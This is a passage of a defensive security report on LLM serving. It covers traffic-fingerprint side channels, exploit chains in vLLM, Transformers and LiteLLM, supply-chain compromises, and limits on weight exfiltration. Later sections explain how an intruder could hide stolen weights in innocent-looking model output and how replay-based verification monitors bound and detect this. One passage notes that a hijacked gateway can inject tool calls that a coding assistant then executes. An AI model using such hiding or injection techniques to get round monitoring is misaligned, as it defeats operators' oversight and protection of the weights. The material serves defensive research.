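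The legal data are better evidence. When a website built on a GPT model sent one token per packet, the attack raised the character-level similarity of the answers from 0.42 to 0.86. Through the GPT-4o API, which groups tokens, the similarity reached only 0.49. *Exposing LLM User Privacy via Traffic Fingerprint Analysis* (2025) describes grouping and padding as largely effective against attempts to reconstruct dialogue. That seems about right for exact wording, but the topic is easier to recover. Through the GPT-4o API, Zhang and colleagues could pick the right topic out of ten for 73% of medical and 81% of legal conversations.

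### Detecting one topic among many

A network observer may only want to know who is asking about a forbidden subject. McDonald and Bar Or (2025), in *Whisper Leak*, tested this on 28 commercially hosted models, using the legality of money laundering as the subject. They wrote 100 versions of the question and sent each one 100 times, mixed with 11,716 unrelated questions from Quora. Random extra spaces kept the prompts from matching cached ones. They then trained classifiers on packet sizes and timings, and tested them on 20 versions of the question held out from training.

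They measured success by the area under the precision-recall curve. *Precision* is the share of alarms that are correct, and *recall* is the share of target conversations that the detector catches. A perfect detector scores 100%, and guessing would have scored about 50% here. The best classifier scored above 97% for 17 of the 28 models. The paper's text puts the threshold at 98%, but its table doesn't support that. Packet sizes usually revealed more than timing. For Mistral Large, sizes alone gave a score of 100% and timing alone gave 64% at most.

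The test favoured the attacker in two ways. Many of the target questions were variants of "is money laundering illegal?", so the answers were probably much alike. Few of the Quora questions would have been about banking law or tax fraud, subjects more likely to cause false alarms. But a real attacker could collect more data, and with one GPT-4o service the score was still rising as the researchers enlarged the dataset to 121,111 conversations.

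*A Large-Scale Benchmark and Risk Assessment of Traffic Analysis Attacks* (Pouryousef, Lopez and colleagues, 2026) reports a broader test on ten open models of about 3 to 15 billion weights. Classifiers sorted new prompts into six categories, such as code generation and summarization. Using only the response traffic, they were right 67.4% of the time (the abstract gives 76.7%), compared with 16.7% for guessing. Some categories had longer prompts, so even with the response protected, an observer could use the size of the encrypted request to identify the category 51.7% of the time.

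The researchers ran the models on their own server without padding, and every conversation belonged to one of the six categories. The study therefore isn't a replication of Whisper Leak, and it can't show how often a detector would raise false alarms in ordinary traffic.

### How many alarms are right

Suppose one conversation in 10,000 is about the target topic. A detector catches 90% of these and wrongly flags 0.1% of the others. Among 10,000 conversations, it will raise 0.9 correct alarms on average and about 10 false ones, so only 0.9/10.9, or about 8%, of its alarms are right. In general,

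precision = r × b / (r × b + f × (1 − b))

where r is the recall, b is the share of conversations on the topic and f is the false-alarm rate. With recall at 90%, the results are:

| Conversations on the topic | Precision if f = 0.1% | Precision if f = 0.001% |
|---|---|---|
| 1 in 100 | 90% | 99.9% |
| 1 in 1,000 | 47% | 99% |
| 1 in 10,000 | 8% | 90% |

The attack is therefore much more useful against a small group that already attracts suspicion than against a whole country. Even 8% may be enough for a government that can investigate further, since the attack narrows 10,000 conversations to about eleven. About ten of the people identified would be wrongly suspected.

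Repeated observation also helps the spy. If a user has two conversations, either both on the topic or neither, and the detector flags both, the odds that they are on the topic rise from 1 in 10,000 to about 81 to 1. But this assumes that false alarms are independent, which may not be true for someone like a banking lawyer, whose ordinary work might set off the detector every week.

McDonald and Bar Or project that, if one conversation in 10,000 is a target, a spy could reach 100% precision on 17 models while catching 5% to 20% of the target conversations. Their test was probably too small to support this. For four models, precision at 50% recall is exactly 10.5%, which is what one false alarm in about 2,343 unrelated conversations (a fifth of the 11,716) would give. So "100%" probably means no false alarms among roughly 2,343 conversations. The true false-alarm rate could still be as high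 as 3/2,343, or 0.13%, and precision at 20% recall could then be as low as 1.5%. Showing that the rate is below 0.001% would require about 300,000 unrelated conversations without a false alarm.

Microsoft's *Whisper Leak* (2025) acknowledges that the amount and variety of the data limit these projections, but calls the threat practical. iTnews' *AI providers plug metadata leak that exposed encrypted chat topics* reports no sign that anyone has used the attack in the wild. This is mildly reassuring at most, because an observer who only records packets leaves no trace.

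### Speculative decoding and answer length

Padding every token to the same length doesn't hide how many tokens the model produces at once. With speculative decoding, the large model accepts more drafted tokens per step when the text is easy to predict, so the pattern of large and small packets depends on the answer.

In *When Speculation Spills Secrets*, Wei, Abdulrazzag and colleagues (2024) recorded these patterns for 50 medical questions and trained a classifier to recognize them. At temperature 0.3, it identified the right question 77.6% to 100% of the time, depending on the drafting method, compared with 2% for guessing. The 77.6% came from a vLLM server more than 1,500 miles away, where accuracy fell to 24% at temperature 1. When the researchers reworded the questions after training, accuracy with three other drafting methods peaked at 19% to 40%, depending on the method. These results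 better indicate how well a network observer could identify strangers' questions.

Timing was a much weaker signal. On the same vLLM server, an earlier method by Carlini and Nasr, which uses the gaps between packets, reached at most 14.4%, and 6.4% under simulated heavy load.

The evidence on commercial services is mixed. Zhang and colleagues report that *Wiretapping LLMs* (Soleimani, Jia and colleagues, 2025) identified about 70% of conversation topics from such patterns. In their own tests, using only the number of tokens per group, they identified 54% to 73% of topics on DeepSeek's API but only 10% to 11% on GPT-4o's, no better than chance with ten topics. They suspect that OpenAI optimizes or rearranges its packets in a way that hides the pattern.

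An ordinary user can exploit speculative decoding too. One drafting method, REST, copies its drafts from a store of existing text, so any drafted tokens the model accepts must be in that store. Wei and colleagues used this to extract about 200,000 distinct token sequences in three hours from a store of 120,000 conversations. An operator that fills such a store with customers' chats could leak pieces of them to other customers, so it should use only public text.

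The length of an answer can also reveal private information. *Time Will Tell* (2024) found that the number of output tokens can depend on private details, such as the language into which a user is translating. McDonald and Bar Or explain that an observer can estimate this number from the response time. If a model writes 50 tokens a second, a translation that needs 100 tokens in one language and 150 in another will take two seconds in the first and three in the second. This timing method should work even if the service sends the whole answer at once.

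### Choosing a defence

| Defence | Measured protection | Delay | Extra traffic | Adopted by |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Random padding | Whisper Leak score fell from 97.5% to 92.9% | Almost none | 5 to 9 times the token text, for up to 48 bytes | Cloudflare, OpenAI, Microsoft Azure; Mistral has a similar field |
| Padding to a fixed size | Identification of 50 questions fell to chance | Almost none | 230 times the token text | ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini websites, combined with grouping |
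| Grouping five tokens | Score fell from 98.2% to 94.8% for GPT-4o-mini, and further for most models tested | Text arrives in small jumps | None | Google, Anthropic and Alibaba group tokens in various sizes |
| Dummy packets | Score fell from 98.1% to 93.3% | Almost none | Total traffic grows 2 to 3 times | No provider named |
| No streaming | Hides individual tokens but not total length or time | User waits for the whole answer | None | An option for API users |

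The adoption column describes late 2025. Its information on the three chat websites comes from Zhang and colleagues. McDonald and Bar Or think providers who group tokens probably do so for other reasons. Zhang and colleagues knew of no company except Cloudflare that padded API traffic, but Microsoft describes a random "obfuscation" field that OpenAI added to streamed responses and Azure copied. xAI also deployed a fix in August 2025. Other providers declined to act or never replied.

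The attack still scores 92.9% after padding, but even a small drop in the score can mean many more false alarms. In the original Whisper Leak test, the four models that scored between 90% and 94% had a projected precision of at most 2.3% at 10% recall. Microsoft's claim that its padding removes the practical risk is therefore plausible for now, although the company is judging its own fix and attackers may improve.

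Dummy packets offer little protection unless there are many of them. In Zhang and colleagues' simulations, adding up to 20% reduced the attack's accuracy by only about 2% on average. With one dummy for every real packet, accuracy fell to between 12% and 39%. Grouping tokens works on its own only if the groups are large. When Wei and colleagues combined the tokens from 20 decoding steps, their classifier still recognized 52% of questions with REST. At 50 steps a second, groups of that size already delay text so that it arrives only every 0.4 seconds.

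Fixed-size padding is the strongest of the streaming defences, and it adds less overhead than the table's factor of 230 implies, because that factor is based only on token text. With 264 bytes of fixed fields, as on DeepSeek's API, a packet would grow from about 268 bytes to 1,288, or roughly five times the size. At 50 packets a second, that is 64 kilobytes a second, which most connections can easily handle.

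Padding alone leaves the timing of packets visible. An operator could also send one equal-sized packet every 100 milliseconds, whether or not new text is ready, and hold any surplus tokens for the next packet. The observer would then see little except how long the answer took, and a few empty packets at the end could round that time up to make it less precise. For very sensitive work, a customer can turn streaming off, but a 500-token answer generated at 50 tokens a second would then take ten seconds to appear.

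Companies that build applications on someone else's model can undo the provider's protection by mistake. Their server receives padded or grouped tokens, unpacks them and often sends them to the user one at a time. Zhang and colleagues identified the topic of 92% of medical conversations on a website built this way, compared with 73% when they watched traffic from the GPT-4o API directly. The application has to pad its own connection to the user.

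An operator can't detect a missing defence from the server's logs, so it has to look at the traffic from the user's side. It can record the packets of some test conversations and compare their sizes with the lengths and numbers of the tokens sent. With fixed-size padding, packet size should be unrelated to either. Microsoft has also published the Whisper Leak code, which an operator can train on traffic from its own service after any change to the gateway, the website or speculative decoding. For that test, the false-alarm rate on a large set of ordinary conversations is more informative than the overall score.

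## Securing inference servers, gateways and model files

An intruder on an inference server can read users' conversations directly, whereas a network observer has to guess at them from packet sizes. The server also holds all or part of the model's weights, and often passwords for cloud storage and databases. The most dangerous flaws allow *remote code execution*, which lets an attacker run their own programs on the server over the network. The attacker can then also change answers or start copying the weights.

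Inference engines have some unusual weak points because their developers built them for speed. The processes inside an engine constantly exchange messages, and several engines did not require a login on these channels because their developers assumed that only trusted machines could reach them. Attackers can also get in through files that users submit, models that an operator downloads, and the gateway in front of the engine.

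### Messages between workers

An engine that runs as several processes has to pass Python objects between them. Python's built-in tool for this is *pickle*, which turns an object into bytes and back. A pickle is a list of instructions for rebuilding the object, and these can include a call to almost any function on the machine. If an attacker sends a pickle that calls the function for running system commands, the receiving program runs the command while it unpacks the message, before it can check the resulting object.

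Oligo Security's *ShadowMQ* describes how this mistake spread. In 2024, the company's researchers noticed that Meta's Llama Stack received messages through ZeroMQ, a messaging library, using a function that unpickles whatever arrives. The connection required no login. The researchers then found nearly identical code in vLLM, SGLang, NVIDIA's TensorRT-LLM and Modular's Max Server. Developers had copied it from project to project, and the vulnerable file in SGLang begins "Adapted from vLLM".

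Meta fixed Llama Stack in October 2024 by replacing pickle with JSON, and Modular switched to msgpack, a similar format, in June 2025. Both formats describe only data such as numbers, text and lists, so reading a message doesn't run any code. NVIDIA kept pickle but added an HMAC, an authentication code that only someone with a secret key can calculate for a message. This blocks outsiders, but an intruder who already controls one worker probably has the key. vLLM replaced the vulnerable engine with its rewritten V1 engine as the default. When Oligo Security published its account, SGLang's fixes were incomplete and Microsoft's research engine Sarathi-Serve had none.

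The vLLM flaw, CVE-2025-30165, was harder for an outsider to exploit than this history suggests. vLLM's advisory, reproduced in OSV's *PYSEC-2026-2017* (2026), describes an attacker who has already taken over a deployment's main host and uses the flaw to take over the others. Someone on the same local network could also redirect the hosts' traffic to their own machine. The flaw is still serious because it could give a thief every part of a model split across several machines.

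A second vLLM flaw shows why operators should test their network settings. OSV's *PYSEC-2026-567* (2026) covers CVE-2025-47277, which three parties reported independently. The flaw could leave another internal connection open to other networks even when the operator had correctly configured a private network interface for it. The fix restricts the connection to that interface. Before the fix, a port scan from outside would have revealed the exposure, which a configuration review would have missed.

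### Images and video from users

A text prompt soon becomes a list of token numbers, which gives an attacker little to work with. Images and videos go through decoders, which are large programs that have to interpret complicated and sometimes damaged files. vLLM's CVE-2026-22778 combined two mistakes in this code, according to the project's advisory in GitLab's *CVE-2026-22778* (2026):

1. The attacker provokes an error in the image library. The error message contains a memory address. Operating systems load programs at random addresses so that attackers can't predict where anything is, and this address gives the location away.
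2. The attacker sends a link to a malicious video. The decoder for JPEG2000, an image format, writes past the end of the memory it has reserved. The extra data overwrites part of the program's memory, and the attacker uses this to run commands.

The flaw affected vLLM versions from 0.8.3 until the fix in 0.14.1, but only on servers running a video model. Its severity is rated 9.8 out of 10, partly because vLLM requires no login by default. Setting an API key didn't prevent the attack, because the "invocations" route processed the attacker's data before checking the key.

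A gateway that forwards only the routes an application needs would have closed that path, although a customer with a valid key could still have attacked through a normal route. Operators can turn off video if they don't need it, or decode it in a separate process that has no passwords or network access, so that another decoder flaw would expose much less.

### Model files

Model files can be dangerous too. Older weight files are often pickles, which can run their author's code when loaded. The *safetensors* format is safer because it stores blocks of numbers and a description of each block, with no code to execute. But a model usually comes with other files, including settings and sometimes Python code. Transformers, Hugging Face's widely used library for loading models, should not run that code unless the user turns on `trust_remote_code`, which many companies forbid their staff to do.

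Pluto Security's *Unauthenticated Remote Code Execution in HuggingFace Transformers via Config Injection* describes how CVE-2026-4372 got around that setting:

1. The attacker publishes a normal-looking model and adds one line to its configuration file, `config.json`. The line sets an internal field, `_attn_implementation_internal`, to the name of a second repository.
2. The victim loads the model in the usual way, with remote code off. The library copies every field in the file into its own settings, including fields that only its developers should set.
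3. This field selects the code that computes attention. When its value has the form "owner/name", the library treats it as the address of a downloadable GPU kernel.
4. The library downloads the second repository and imports it as Python code, which runs at once. The model then finishes loading, and the victim sees no warning.

The developers had tried to prevent this by making the library discard the public version of the field when it read a configuration file, but the library did not discard the internal version. Safetensors would have made no difference, because the weight file was harmless.

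The attack works only if the victim has installed an optional package called `kernels`. Pluto Security gives the vulnerable versions as 4.56.0 to 5.2.x, while NVD's *CVE-2026-4372 Detail* lists everything before 5.3.0. The narrower range is probably right, since the researchers who found the flaw traced the vulnerable code to 4.56.0, but upgrading to 5.3.0 fixes it in either case. That version, released on March 4, 2026, blocks such values and asks for consent before it loads an untrusted kernel, according to SiliconANGLE (2026).

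The scale is harder to judge. Pluto Security counted about 232 million downloads of vulnerable versions in 27 weeks, but automated systems download the same package repeatedly. The `kernels` package had only about 1.7 million downloads over the period, less than 1% as many. The finders reply that the people who install it tend to run GPU servers with valuable credentials, which is plausible. They cite a real but cruder attack, in which a malicious repository called Open-OSS/privacy-filter reached about 244,000 downloads in under 18 hours, even though victims had to run a script themselves.

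Many users were slow to upgrade. Nearly three months after the fix, vulnerable versions still made up around 23% of weekly installations.

vLLM has had similar problems. GitLab describes a flaw, CVE-2026-22807, in which the engine ran Python code from a model's repository at startup without checking `trust_remote_code`. Before version 0.22.0, another flaw let attackers run code on a server by publishing a malicious model, according to NVD's *CVE-2026-41523* (2026). There the engine relied on an `assert` statement for a security check, and Python skips those statements when it runs in optimized mode. With a record like this, an operator should treat loading an unknown model as running a stranger's program, whatever the settings.

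That means opening new models first on an isolated machine that stores no passwords and has no internet access. Staff can check the configuration there, including whether it contains the field above, and copy approved files to an internal store. Production servers then load models only from that store.

### Gateways

A gateway can be a better target than the engine behind it. LiteLLM, a popular open-source gateway, lets applications reach more than 100 model providers through one interface, so it needs an account key for every provider its owner uses. An attacker who takes over the server gets all those keys, the secrets that decrypt its stored credentials, and every prompt and response that passes through (The Hacker News, 2026).

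CVE-2026-35029 let any logged-in LiteLLM user change the gateway's settings, because the `/config/update` route didn't check whether the user was an administrator. Zenity Labs' *A Read-Only Account is All it Takes to Own a LiteLLM Server* shows how someone with a read-only account could use this to read a file on the server. The attacker changes the setting for the dashboard logo's file location to `/app/.env`, a file where operators often keep passwords. They then request the logo, which doesn't require a login, and the gateway returns the contents of the file.

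The same flaw let an attacker replace the administrator's password or run their own Python code on the gateway, according to GitLab's *CVE-2026-35029* (2026). LiteLLM's founders, Dholakia and Jaffer (2026), say in *Security Update* that version 1.83.0 fixed it. Infosecurity Magazine gives 1.83.9 as the first version safe from both this flaw and a second one, CVE-2026-59823, which the security company Check Point disclosed in October 2026. The second flaw let an attacker redirect the gateway's outgoing requests to another address and collect the provider keys in them.

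Attackers have used at least two other LiteLLM flaws. CVE-2026-42208 was an SQL injection. To look up an API key, LiteLLM put the caller's text directly into a database command, so a "key" that contained its own commands could read or change the data. Attacks began within 36 hours of disclosure, according to The Hacker News' *LiteLLM CVE-2026-42208 SQL Injection Exploited within 36 Hours of Disclosure* (2026). CVE-2026-59822 affected connections to outside tools. If a login failed, the gateway sometimes continued with the request as an anonymous user. Corgea's *CVE-2026-59822 LiteLLM MCP Streamable HTTP Auth Bypass* reports that CISA, the US cybersecurity agency, added it to its list of exploited vulnerabilities on September 2, 2026.

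Obsidian Security's *Breaking LiteLLM* describes another chain of three flaws that gave an ordinary user full control of the server. It also shows that a hijacked gateway can insert tool calls into a model's answers. A programming assistant such as Claude Code may then carry out the attacker's instructions on a developer's computer.

| Flaw | What the attacker needs | What the attacker gains | Fixed in | Known attacks |
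|---|---|---|---|---|
| CVE-2026-35029 | Any account | Files, administrator access, control of the server | 1.83.0 or 1.83.9 | Attempts on decoy servers |
| CVE-2026-59823 | Any account | Provider keys | 1.83.9 | None reported |
| CVE-2026-42208 | Nothing | The gateway's database and credentials | 1.83.7 | Yes |
| CVE-2026-59822 | Nothing | Use of connected tools | 1.84.0 | Yes |
| Obsidian's three flaws | An ordinary account | Control of the server | 1.83.14 | None reported |

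The evidence for CVE-2026-35029 comes from decoy servers, or *honeypots*, that Zenity Labs ran from February to June 2026. They received about 3,900 requests to LiteLLM's administrative routes from 73 addresses. The first attempt to change settings arrived on April 7, one day after the flaw became public, and attempts to read files through the logo setting followed in May. But the attackers almost always sent no key or a well-known default key, and the researchers saw none using a low-privilege account. The attackers were using the published method on gateways that had no proper login. Installing the fix for the missing role check may not protect these gateways, because anyone with the default key is already an administrator.

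Zenity Labs' *Threat Actors Are Trying to Turn LiteLLM's Connection-Test Into a Key-Exfiltration Channel* describes another attack that relies on a missing or default key. The attacker asks the gateway to test its connection to a new "provider", which is really the attacker's server, and gives the name of a stored secret as the password. The gateway replaces the name with the secret and sends it to that server.

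### A poisoned update

On March 24, 2026, attackers published two malicious versions of the LiteLLM package, 1.82.7 and 1.82.8, on PyPI, the main public store of Python packages. Datadog Security Labs' *LiteLLM and Telnyx compromised on PyPI* (2026) links the attack to a campaign that had begun five days earlier with Trivy, a tool that scans software for vulnerabilities. Dholakia and Jaffer confirm the incident.

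The malware collected login keys, cloud passwords and the contents of `.env` files, according to Paganini's *Malicious LiteLLM versions linked to TeamPCP supply chain attack* (2026). It also installed a back door so the attackers could return. Removing the package was therefore not enough, and Help Net Security's *LiteLLM PyPI packages compromised in expanding TeamPCP supply chain attacks* quotes advice to replace every exposed credential and, in many cases, rebuild the machine from a clean copy.

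This incident shows that installing updates quickly can also be risky. Operators who automatically installed each new version could have received the malware, but those who waited a week to install the fix for CVE-2026-42208 gave attackers several days to exploit the flaw. To manage both risks, an operator can pin the exact version and cryptographic hash of every package, so that none updates automatically. When a serious flaw appears, the operator can block the affected route first, then review and install the release that fixes it.

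### How many servers are exposed

Researchers find exposed servers by scanning the internet, and their counts depend heavily on what they look for.

| What they counted | Result | Method | Main limitation |
|---|---|---|---|
| ZeroMQ connections (Oligo Security) | Thousands | Searching for the bytes with which ZeroMQ opens a connection | Many other programs use ZeroMQ, and the bytes don't show whether the receiver uses pickle |
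| LiteLLM gateways, February 2026 (Wiz) | 3,074, of which 294 accepted the default key | Trying the default key on public servers | Some servers may be honeypots |
| LiteLLM gateways, April 2026 (Criminal IP) | More than 2,000 | Searching for the page title "LiteLLM" on port 4000 | Misses other ports and doesn't test logins |

The scan by Wiz, a cloud security company, is the most useful because it tested the logins. Expert Insights' *LiteLLM Security Gaps Open Paths to Cloud Compromise* reports that 191 of the 294 servers required no login, which leaves 103 that used the published default key, `sk-1234`. Criminal IP considers every gateway in its own count misconfigured simply because it is on the public internet. That seems too strict, since a company may have good reasons to offer a gateway to remote users, but keeping the administrative pages private would still be safer.

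All these counts are far below the estimate for the Ollama memory leak described earlier. Not every reachable system is vulnerable, but attackers run the same scans. eSecurity Planet's *Wiz Finds Active LiteLLM and MCP Attacks Targeting AI Infrastructure* (2026) reports that Wiz's honeypots recorded sustained attacks on LiteLLM and other AI services over 90 days, including attempts to mine cryptocurrency.

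### Hosting customers' own models

Some operators let customers upload models and run them on shared machines. Because a model can contain code, these customers can effectively run programs on those machines, which removes the main obstacle to the Rowhammer and LeftoverLocals attacks described earlier.

Operators commonly put each customer in a *container*, which gives a program its own view of files, processes and network connections. All containers on a machine still share the host's operating-system kernel, the core software that controls the hardware (unrelated to GPU kernels). A flaw in the kernel can let a customer break out of its container. A virtual machine is a stronger barrier because it has its own operating system.

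Giving containers access to GPUs weakens their isolation further. NVIDIA's Container Toolkit runs on the host with full privileges and connects the GPU to each container as it starts. In September 2024, Wiz disclosed CVE-2024-0132, which let a specially prepared container reach the host's entire file system. The toolkit checked a file path and used it a moment later, and the container could change where the path led in between. In July 2025, Wiz disclosed CVE-2025-23266. The toolkit ran a privileged helper program that accepted settings from the customer's container, including one that could make the helper load the customer's code. A three-line build file was enough to exploit this. Version 1.17.8 of the toolkit fixes both flaws.

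Wiz also showed in 2024 how such break-outs could affect other customers. At Hugging Face, Wiz's researchers uploaded a pickled model that ran their code when the service loaded it. From inside the container, they obtained the host machine's cloud credentials, which gave them a route to other customers' models. At Replicate, another hosting company, their container shared a network with a process that handled the queue of customers' requests. By inserting data into that process's connection, they could have read other people's prompts and changed their results. Both companies fixed the problems after Wiz reported them.

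An attacker can sometimes cross this boundary without exploiting a flaw. In Kubernetes, the software many operators use to manage containers, a *privileged pod* is a group of containers with nearly full access to its host. Paganini reports that the malicious LiteLLM versions used such pods to spread from machine to machine. Anyone who can create a privileged pod can bypass the isolation of everything else on that host, so operators should block these pods on machines that serve models.

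### What to secure first

An operator can't fix everything at once. The following order starts with measures that also help against flaws nobody has found yet:

1. **Put servers on private networks.** Only the gateway's user-facing routes should be reachable from outside. Worker connections should listen on one named private interface, and administrative pages should need a separate internal connection. Outgoing traffic needs limits too. If a gateway can contact only its approved model providers, an attacker can't have it send keys to an unknown server. A port scan from outside will show whether the settings work.
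2. **Require a login on every route.** The operator should replace default keys, give each user as few rights as possible, and try every administrative action with a low-privilege account. It should also send requests with no key and with an invented one, since CVE-2026-59822 accepted the latter. Messages between workers need authentication as well.
3. **Use file and message formats that can't run code.** That means safetensors for weights, and JSON or msgpack for messages. Approved models should come from an internal store.
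4. **Patch quickly and deliberately.** All the LiteLLM flaws in the table are fixed in version 1.84.0. If attackers could reach a vulnerable gateway before the upgrade, the operator should assume that they have its keys and replace them, because a patch doesn't make a stolen key useless.
5. **Give each level of trust its own machines.** Customers' uploaded models, untested downloads and the operator's most valuable weights should not share a host or a GPU. The credentials on one group of machines should not work on another. Given the cost of separate hardware, an operator may reserve it for customers who can run their own code and use ordinary shared servers for those who only send prompts.

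## Limiting how fast weights can leave an inference server

An intruder who controls an inference server can try to copy the model's weights, and the owner can't undo a successful theft. Anthropic's *Activating AI Safety Level 3 Protections* (2025) notes that a thief could run the stolen model on other machines, without the company's monitoring or safeguards. The thief can also train the model a little further so that it stops refusing harmful requests, and the owner can't close the thief's account or patch the copy. In a proposal for regulating advanced AI, Anthropic (2026) counts unauthorized *exfiltration* of weights (moving them out of the owner's systems) as a critical safety incident.

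Model weights are hardest to protect during serving. An owner can encrypt a backup and lock away the key, or disconnect a training cluster from the public internet, but an inference server needs the weights in usable form and has to keep sending data to outside users. Popular models run on many such servers, some of them in other companies' data centres. However, the very large size of the weights and the predictable output of an uncompromised server both help the owner protect them.

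### Security levels and what Anthropic promises

In 2024 the American research institute RAND published *Securing AI Model Weights*, which defines five security levels by the attackers a system can probably stop. Rinberg and colleagues summarize them as follows:

| Level | Attackers the system can probably stop |
|---|---|
| SL1 | Amateurs |
| SL2 | Professionals who make a moderate effort or have no particular target |
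| SL3 | Cybercrime syndicates and insiders |
| SL4 | Leading cyber-capable institutions, in most of their standard operations |
| SL5 | The most capable of those institutions, in most of their top-priority operations |

Anthropic has its own scale, the AI Safety Levels. It activated the third, ASL-3, in May 2025 for Claude Opus 4, with more than 100 new security controls. To access the weights, employees must use a physical security key, give a reason and get a second person's approval, and their access is temporary. Company devices run only approved software. Code changes in the most sensitive repositories need cryptographic signatures and sometimes extra reviews. Cloud partners that host the models must have equivalent controls. Anthropic's plans from 2024 also included fake model weights that would reveal an intruder who opened them.

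ASL-3 is meant to protect against criminal groups, terrorists, corporate spies and untargeted attacks by states. It excludes states that specifically target Anthropic, about ten other groups with similar resources, and "sophisticated insiders", a term that includes anyone who has standing access to systems that process the weights or can request temporary access. Anthropic's version history (2026) shows that the company added the exclusion of sophisticated insiders on May 14, 2025, eight days before it announced ASL-3. The previous version had explicitly excluded only highly sophisticated insiders compromised by a state. Theft by an engineer who maintains the inference servers is therefore outside the standard's scope, although the two-person rule should make it harder.

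Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.4* (2026), in force since July 8, promises to maintain or improve the ASL-3 protections. It recommends that the whole industry adopt security roughly at SL4 for models that could replace the few experts able to design new chemical or biological weapons, and for models that could automate AI research. Anthropic says it can't commit to following these recommendations on its own. GovAI's *Anthropic's RSP v3.0* explains that the company had previously promised to pause development if it couldn't put the required protections in place in time. Anthropic now argues that some of its old commitments make sense only if competitors match them.

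Anthropic's public promise therefore seems close to SL3 against outside criminals and weaker against insiders. Anthropic's *Frontier Safety Roadmap* (2026) says the company has also begun two "moonshot" research projects. Its policy says such projects aim for unprecedented security against the best-resourced attackers.

### Capping outgoing data

An *egress limit* caps how much data may leave a protected network in a given time. It works because the text a server sends is tiny compared with the model's weights. Suppose a server generates 2,000 tokens a second across all its users. At about 4 bytes per token, it sends 8 kilobytes a second, or 0.7 GB a day. Over an unrestricted 100-gigabit connection, an intruder could copy a 1 TB model in 80 seconds. If the operator caps the server at twice its normal traffic, the copy takes about two years, even if the intruder uses the whole allowance.

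The theft would be much faster if the intruder controlled many servers. With 1,000, each could send a different thousandth of the model, and the theft would take about 17 hours under the same cap. An operator can respond by setting an alarm to go off when the total sent rises slightly above normal. If the threshold is 10% above normal, the intruder could add only about 69 GB a day without being noticed and would need two weeks. Rinberg and colleagues also recommend blocking any outgoing message that has no matching request from outside, so that an intruder can't simply open a connection and send files.

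The padding that hides token lengths from network observers can weaken the cap. If each 4-byte token leaves in a 1,288-byte packet, as in the earlier estimate for a padded API, normal traffic is about 300 times larger, and the cap must rise by the same factor to let it through. The operator should therefore measure and limit the plain text inside the protected network, before the gateway adds the padding.

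In May 2025 Anthropic called its egress limits "preliminary" and didn't publish a figure for them. It expected to eventually make them so low that an intruder would have great difficulty getting the weights out before someone noticed. Anthropic said that working on the limits also made it find out how data was leaving its systems, which helped it detect attacks. It may eventually have to keep weights on networks with no outside connection, but a server that answers the public can't be completely cut off.

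### Data hidden in ordinary answers

A cap has to leave room for legitimate answers, and an intruder can hide data in answers that look innocent. This is called *steganography*. A language model often has several reasonable next words, and the choice between two of them can convey one bit to an accomplice who knows what to look for. If the intruder could choose freely from a vocabulary of 65,536 tokens, each token could convey 16 bits.

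An operator can catch clumsy attempts to hide weights in answers by searching for long strings of numbers or using a language model to flag improbable text. But neither method will catch an intruder who chooses only natural words. Replaying a request is a stronger check because, with a known seed, an uncompromised server should return one particular token at nearly every position.

Rinberg and colleagues designed a defence that uses replay. They assume that the intruder controls everything the inference server sends, and that an accomplice outside can send any prompts and may even know the seeds. They rule out other ways of sending information, such as varying the timing of packets. Several parts of the system also have to remain trustworthy:

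- The API server keeps a complete log of prompts, answers and seeds, which the intruder can't alter.
- A separate verification server replays a random sample of the answers using a trusted copy of the model.
- The intruder can't predict or influence which answers the verification server will check.
- The intruder can't choose the seeds, because the choice of seed could itself convey a message.

To avoid detection, the intruder can then send only tokens that the checker would accept. This limits the hidden message:

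hidden bits ≤ sum over all positions of log₂(number of acceptable tokens)

Suppose an answer has 500 tokens. At 490 positions the checker accepts only one token, so the intruder can't hide any information there. At the other ten it accepts two, because rounding could have produced either, so the intruder can hide at most one bit at each. The whole answer can therefore hide at most 10 bits, compared with 8,000 if the intruder could choose every token freely.

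The checker needs some tolerance, because in tests with Qwen3-30B-A3B about 0.1% of honest tokens got the worst possible score. Rinberg and colleagues therefore also look at how highly the model ranked a token. If a low-scoring token is among the model's top eight or so, they call it "suspicious" and count it as at most 3 hidden bits. If it ranks lower, they call it "dangerous" and count it as the full 16 bits.

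For Qwen3-30B-A3B, they report that this limits hidden data to less than 0.5% of what an unchecked server could send. In their example, an inference server holds a 1 TB model and sends 1,000 GB of traffic a day. Stealing the weights would take about a day without checks but more than 200 days with them, because less than 5 GB a day could escape. (The paper gives the traffic as "1000Gb", which normally means gigabits, but the calculation works only with gigabytes.) At 16 bits per token, the 0.5% limit is 0.08 bits per token.

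The limit is lower if the accomplice doesn't know the seeds and the server has no time to search for convenient answers. About 2% of positions then allow a choice of two tokens, which gives roughly 0.02 bits per token. The paper describes an even stricter set-up, in which the server receives its random numbers one token at a time. But the printed formula gives 0.86 bits per token for the same values, so it probably contains a mistake.

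The paper also gives two different false-alarm rates. The rate is below 10⁻² (1%) in the abstract but 10⁻²% (0.01%) in the introduction. The results show the trade-off between false alarms and hidden data only as curves, and the text doesn't settle which figure is right. Both rates are per token. If tokens are flagged independently, a 1% rate would flag at least one token in 99% of honest 500-token answers, and a 0.01% rate would do so in about 5%. Either would be too many if every flag set off an alarm. Rinberg and colleagues left operators to decide how to combine the flags.

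### Adding up weak evidence

Ortega-Fernandez and colleagues took up that problem in October 2026 (Keri Warr of Anthropic is an author of both papers). They chose the simple policy of raising an alarm at the first dangerous token, which Rinberg and colleagues had not recommended. It flagged almost every honest stream and missed every stream from an attacker who didn't know the seed.

The attacker avoided detection because its tokens always ranked near the top, so the policy never classed them as dangerous. An honest server draws tokens at random and sometimes picks one that the model ranked quite low. When rounding changes one of those draws, the token has both a poor score and a low rank, so honest answers looked more suspicious than the attack on this measure.

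The new test instead looks for tokens that should have lost by a wide margin. An attacker who doesn't know the seed can't tell which token the server should return, so it often returns one of these, whereas rounding rarely produces them. For each answer, the test multiplies the evidence by 1 + λ(A − q), where A is 1 if the answer contains such a token and 0 if it doesn't, and q is a cautious estimate of how often an honest server's answers contain one. The test also needs a value for λ, which determines how much one answer counts.

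Before the test looks at answer number j, it estimates the current rate of wide mismatches from the earlier answers:

r = (earlier answers with a wide mismatch + ½) / j

λ = (r − q) / (q(1 − q)), but never below 0 or above 0.5/q

Suppose q is 5% and two of the first nine answers had a wide mismatch. For the tenth, r is 2.5/10 = 25%, and λ is 0.20/0.0475, or about 4.2. The evidence then grows fivefold if the tenth answer also has a wide mismatch, and shrinks by about a fifth if it doesn't. The upper limit on λ prevents any single answer from cutting the evidence by more than half. If r is no higher than q, λ is zero and the evidence doesn't change.

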